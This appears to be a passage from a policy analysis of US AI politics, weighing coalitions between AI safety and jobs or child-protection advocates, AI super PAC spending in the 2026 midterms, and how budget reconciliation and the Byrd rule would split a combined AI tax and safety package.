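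Some people who work on present harms fear that talk of extinction distracts from those harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in three survey experiments with about 10,800 people, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). Participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate harms or emphasized its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which remained their greater concern.

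A campaign can therefore probably raise both subjects without losing the public's attention to either. Congress has less time to divide between them, as Senator Ted Cruz's canceled committee session showed. A survey of newspaper readers would not have detected this competition for time.

### A lesson from climate policy?

Neither study tested a combined law, but researchers have tested combined packages for climate policy. *Combining climate, economic, and social policy builds public support for climate action in the US* (Bergquist, Mildenberger and Stokes, 2020) reports an experiment in which Americans judged randomly assembled packages of policies. Because the packages were random, the researchers could estimate how much each policy raised or lowered support. Packages won more support when they included economic and social measures such as affordable housing, a $15 minimum wage or a job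 guarantee.

Casar's tax would fund something close to a job guarantee, so the result is encouraging for anyone who wants to attach frontier safety measures to the tax. But climate policy can raise household energy bills, and a job or a higher wage compensates people for that. Testing frontier models imposes almost no noticeable cost on households, so there is less to compensate them for.

Frontier safety also has less support left to gain. Suppose 80% of voters want frontier testing and 90% want child protection. If people support a package of the two only when they like both halves, it gets 70% to 80%, which is no better than testing alone. If liking either half is enough, it gets 90% to 100%. The climate experiment suggests that popular additions attract more people than they repel, but a measure that starts at 80% can gain at most 20 points.

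A package could increase the number of people who base their vote on the issue. For example, in a district where 1,000 people would change their vote over frontier safety and 5,000 over jobs, a representative who opposes a combined bill risks losing up to 6,000 votes, compared with 1,000 for opposing the safety bill alone. But if the bill funds its jobs measures with a tax that would lead 4,000 other people to vote against the representative, supporting it becomes risky too.

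Survey respondents also judge a package without hearing from its opponents. A package that leads by ten points in an experiment could lose that lead after a month of attack ads.

### Does AI safety need a mass movement?

Safety advocates disagree about whether to seek the support of people whose main concern is jobs, children or data centers. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (ordinary people outside the field) argues that they should. For years, the field relied on experts who spoke privately to officials and executives. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First argues that this approach can't match the industry's money, and that Congress will write AI laws to suit whichever organized groups show up. Existential risk already ranks last among the public's worries about AI, so on this view safety advocates have little to lose by joining a coalition.

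Catastrophic AI risk attracts few people on its own. Stop the AI Race, a march outside Anthropic's San Francisco office in March 2026, drew a couple of hundred people at most. In February, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the best-known writers on extinction risk, had met Bernie Sanders. In September, Sanders and Casar proposed a ban on superintelligence. A populist politician had added extinction to an agenda about billionaires and jobs, though the meeting may not have led to the bill. Also in September, Sanders appeared with former Trump adviser Steve Bannon at an event called the Pro-Human AI Assembly, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

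Leicht, in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, argued the opposite in September 2025. Leicht's best argument is that a movement needs a stable demand, while useful safety policy keeps changing with the technology. A movement built around pausing at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, would now be fighting for a rule that nobody could apply. Road safety campaigners can move from seat belts to speed limits because they can see whether deaths fall. Members of an AI safety movement can't see whether the risk of extinction falls, so they are likely to drift toward goals they can see, such as stopping a data center.

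Leicht also thinks an organized movement could discredit support that already exists. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year ban on state AI laws, and Leicht thinks this was partly because senators believed the public opposition was genuine. If safety funders had organized that opposition, the ban's supporters could have dismissed it as manufactured. A movement's worst members can also damage the experts' credibility. In April 2026, police arrested a 20-year-old man after a Molotov cocktail attack on Sam Altman's house. He had reportedly posted 34 messages in the public chat forum of PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt AI development. PauseAI condemned the attack but still had to explain the connection.

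There is some evidence of drift in the fight over data centers. Making data centers pay for grid upgrades does nothing for frontier safety, yet the House passed a voluntary version of that rule by 417 votes to 3. No frontier safety bill has come near that margin.

So far the public has not split along party lines. Few Americans in the AP-NORC poll thought either party was better at handling AI. In *Trump and AI*, 77% of Republicans approved of Trump's performance as president, but only 40% approved of his AI policy and 42% were unsure about it. Those undecided Republicans might support model testing, but might reject it if they came to see it as part of a plan by Sanders to take half of every large AI company.

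A coalition also needs willing partners on the other side. In *The Siren Song of AI Safety*, Chen urges people who care about AI's present harms to resist the "AI safety" label. Chen fears it will produce a technical bureaucracy that leaves companies' data collection unchallenged. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* suggests organizing around the issue of concentrated power and wealth instead. This is sensible because both groups could support outside control of frontier developers.

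Transformer's side is right that safety advocates are too few to win alone, and Leicht is right that a single movement would probably lose sight of frontier risk. Leicht would prefer many single-issue groups, such as Encode, which began with young people and has worked on laws against AI-made sexual images of children. A parents' group and a safety group could then support each other's bills without the safety group having to count a chatbot law as its own victory. But a narrow group can still lose to a determined White House, as Encode did when it backed HB 286.

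### What the campaign money bought

AI companies tried to influence the 2026 elections mainly through super PACs, political funds that can spend unlimited amounts but can't give money directly to candidates. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counted more than $180 million in donations from AI companies and wealthy individuals to super PACs and related groups. Stan reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million on races for 68 House and Senate seats. Leading the Future, the larger network, supports light federal rules that override state laws. Public First supports stronger safeguards and gets much of its money from Anthropic, so both groups depend partly on companies that the laws would regulate.

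The most expensive contest was a Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who co-wrote the state's RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety. The industry's spending may have helped defeat Bores, but the seat didn't go to an opponent of regulation. The spending might still frighten other legislators who are considering similar laws.

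In South Carolina's Senate race, funds linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Republican Darline Graham. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, found that candidates backed by cryptocurrency and AI super PACs had lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called. These results are weak evidence that voters punished candidates for their views on AI, because Republicans did badly across the country and most Republicans backed by either AI network lost, including some backed by the network that wants more safeguards.

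Many of the ads funded by AI super PACs did not mention AI. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) describes one that praised a Utah Democrat for having "fought back against MAGA" and another that called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". The super PACs would presumably have advertised lighter AI regulation if they had expected it to win votes.

In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, Trahan (2026) argues that the midterms gave Democrats a reason to act before 2028. The votes on data centers are stronger evidence for this than the congressional results, because people choose a senator for many reasons.

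### How a package could split in Congress

Democrats won at least 54 Senate seats and about 255 House seats (Mesa, *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats*, 2026). They plan bills on independent testing of advanced models, consumer protection, company liability and data centers (EconoTimes, *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability*, 2026). Even with every Democrat's support, each bill would need up to six Republican votes to reach the 60 usually required to end Senate debate.

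Budget reconciliation avoids the 60-vote requirement. The House and Senate first agree on a budget that instructs committees to change taxes or spending by certain amounts. Senate rules limit debate on the resulting bill, so opponents can't filibuster it and a simple majority can pass it. Faivre and Cen count this as a major advantage of taxing AI. Senate Democrats could lose three of their own votes and still have 51.

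But a rule named after Senator Robert Byrd limits what the bill can contain. A senator can object to any provision that doesn't change federal spending or revenue, or whose effect on the budget is incidental to its purpose. The Senate then removes the provision unless 60 senators vote to keep it. In 2021 the Senate's parliamentarian, who advises on the rules, concluded that a $15 minimum wage broke this rule, although it would have affected the federal budget. A ban on releasing untested models would have an even weaker case for inclusion.

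| Part of a package | Could it pass through reconciliation? |
|---|---|
| Tax on tokens, AI revenue or compute | Yes |
| Money for public jobs or retraining | Yes |
| Money for government model testers | Yes |
| Lower tax for developers that pass outside tests | Possibly |
| Required tests or approval before release | Almost certainly not |
| Incident reports and audits | Almost certainly not |
| Age checks for chatbots | Almost certainly not |

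Child protection and most frontier safety rules would therefore be left out of a package, while nearly all the provisions for displaced workers could stay in. Congress could pay for more inspectors, but it would have to give them power over companies in a separate law.

The lower tax is the most promising way to keep some safety policy in the bill. In 2022 Democrats used reconciliation to offer larger clean energy tax credits to companies that met wage and apprenticeship standards. An AI tax could similarly fall from 3% to 2% for a developer whose models passed outside tests. A company with $20 billion in taxable sales would save $200 million a year, which is a good reason to have its models tested. But it could instead pay the extra $200 million and release a model that had failed.

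Republicans tried something similar in 2025, when they tied their ban on state AI laws to federal broadband money so that it would fit in a reconciliation bill. Careful drafting can get a provision past the Byrd rule, but the provision still needs senators' support. The Senate removed the ban in the 99 to 1 vote, which Legis1's *This Week in AI on Capitol Hill* calls a bipartisan rebuke.

Trump could also veto an AI tax passed through reconciliation. Overriding him would take two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if every member voted. That would require all the Democrats plus about 13 Republican senators and 35 Republican representatives. An AI tax is therefore unlikely to become law before January 2029 unless Trump wants something else in the same bill.

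If Democrats then held the presidency and a similar majority in Congress, they could pass Casar's tax without Republican votes. A licensing law would still need at least six Republican senators. Unions would already have their jobs program, so safety advocates would have less help finding those six votes. The advocates could ask Democrats to delay the tax until both halves were ready, but that would leave laid-off workers without aid because of a dispute over model testing.

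Before 2029, safety rules may have the better chance. Republican senator Josh Hawley already wants to formalize the administration's informal testing, and a testing law would not require Republicans to vote for a tax. Supporters could also attach it to the defense bill, which Congress passes every year and presidents rarely veto. But *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that Republican senator John Kennedy said in September that passing an AI bill "would be impossible" before the elections and probably in the weeks after them.
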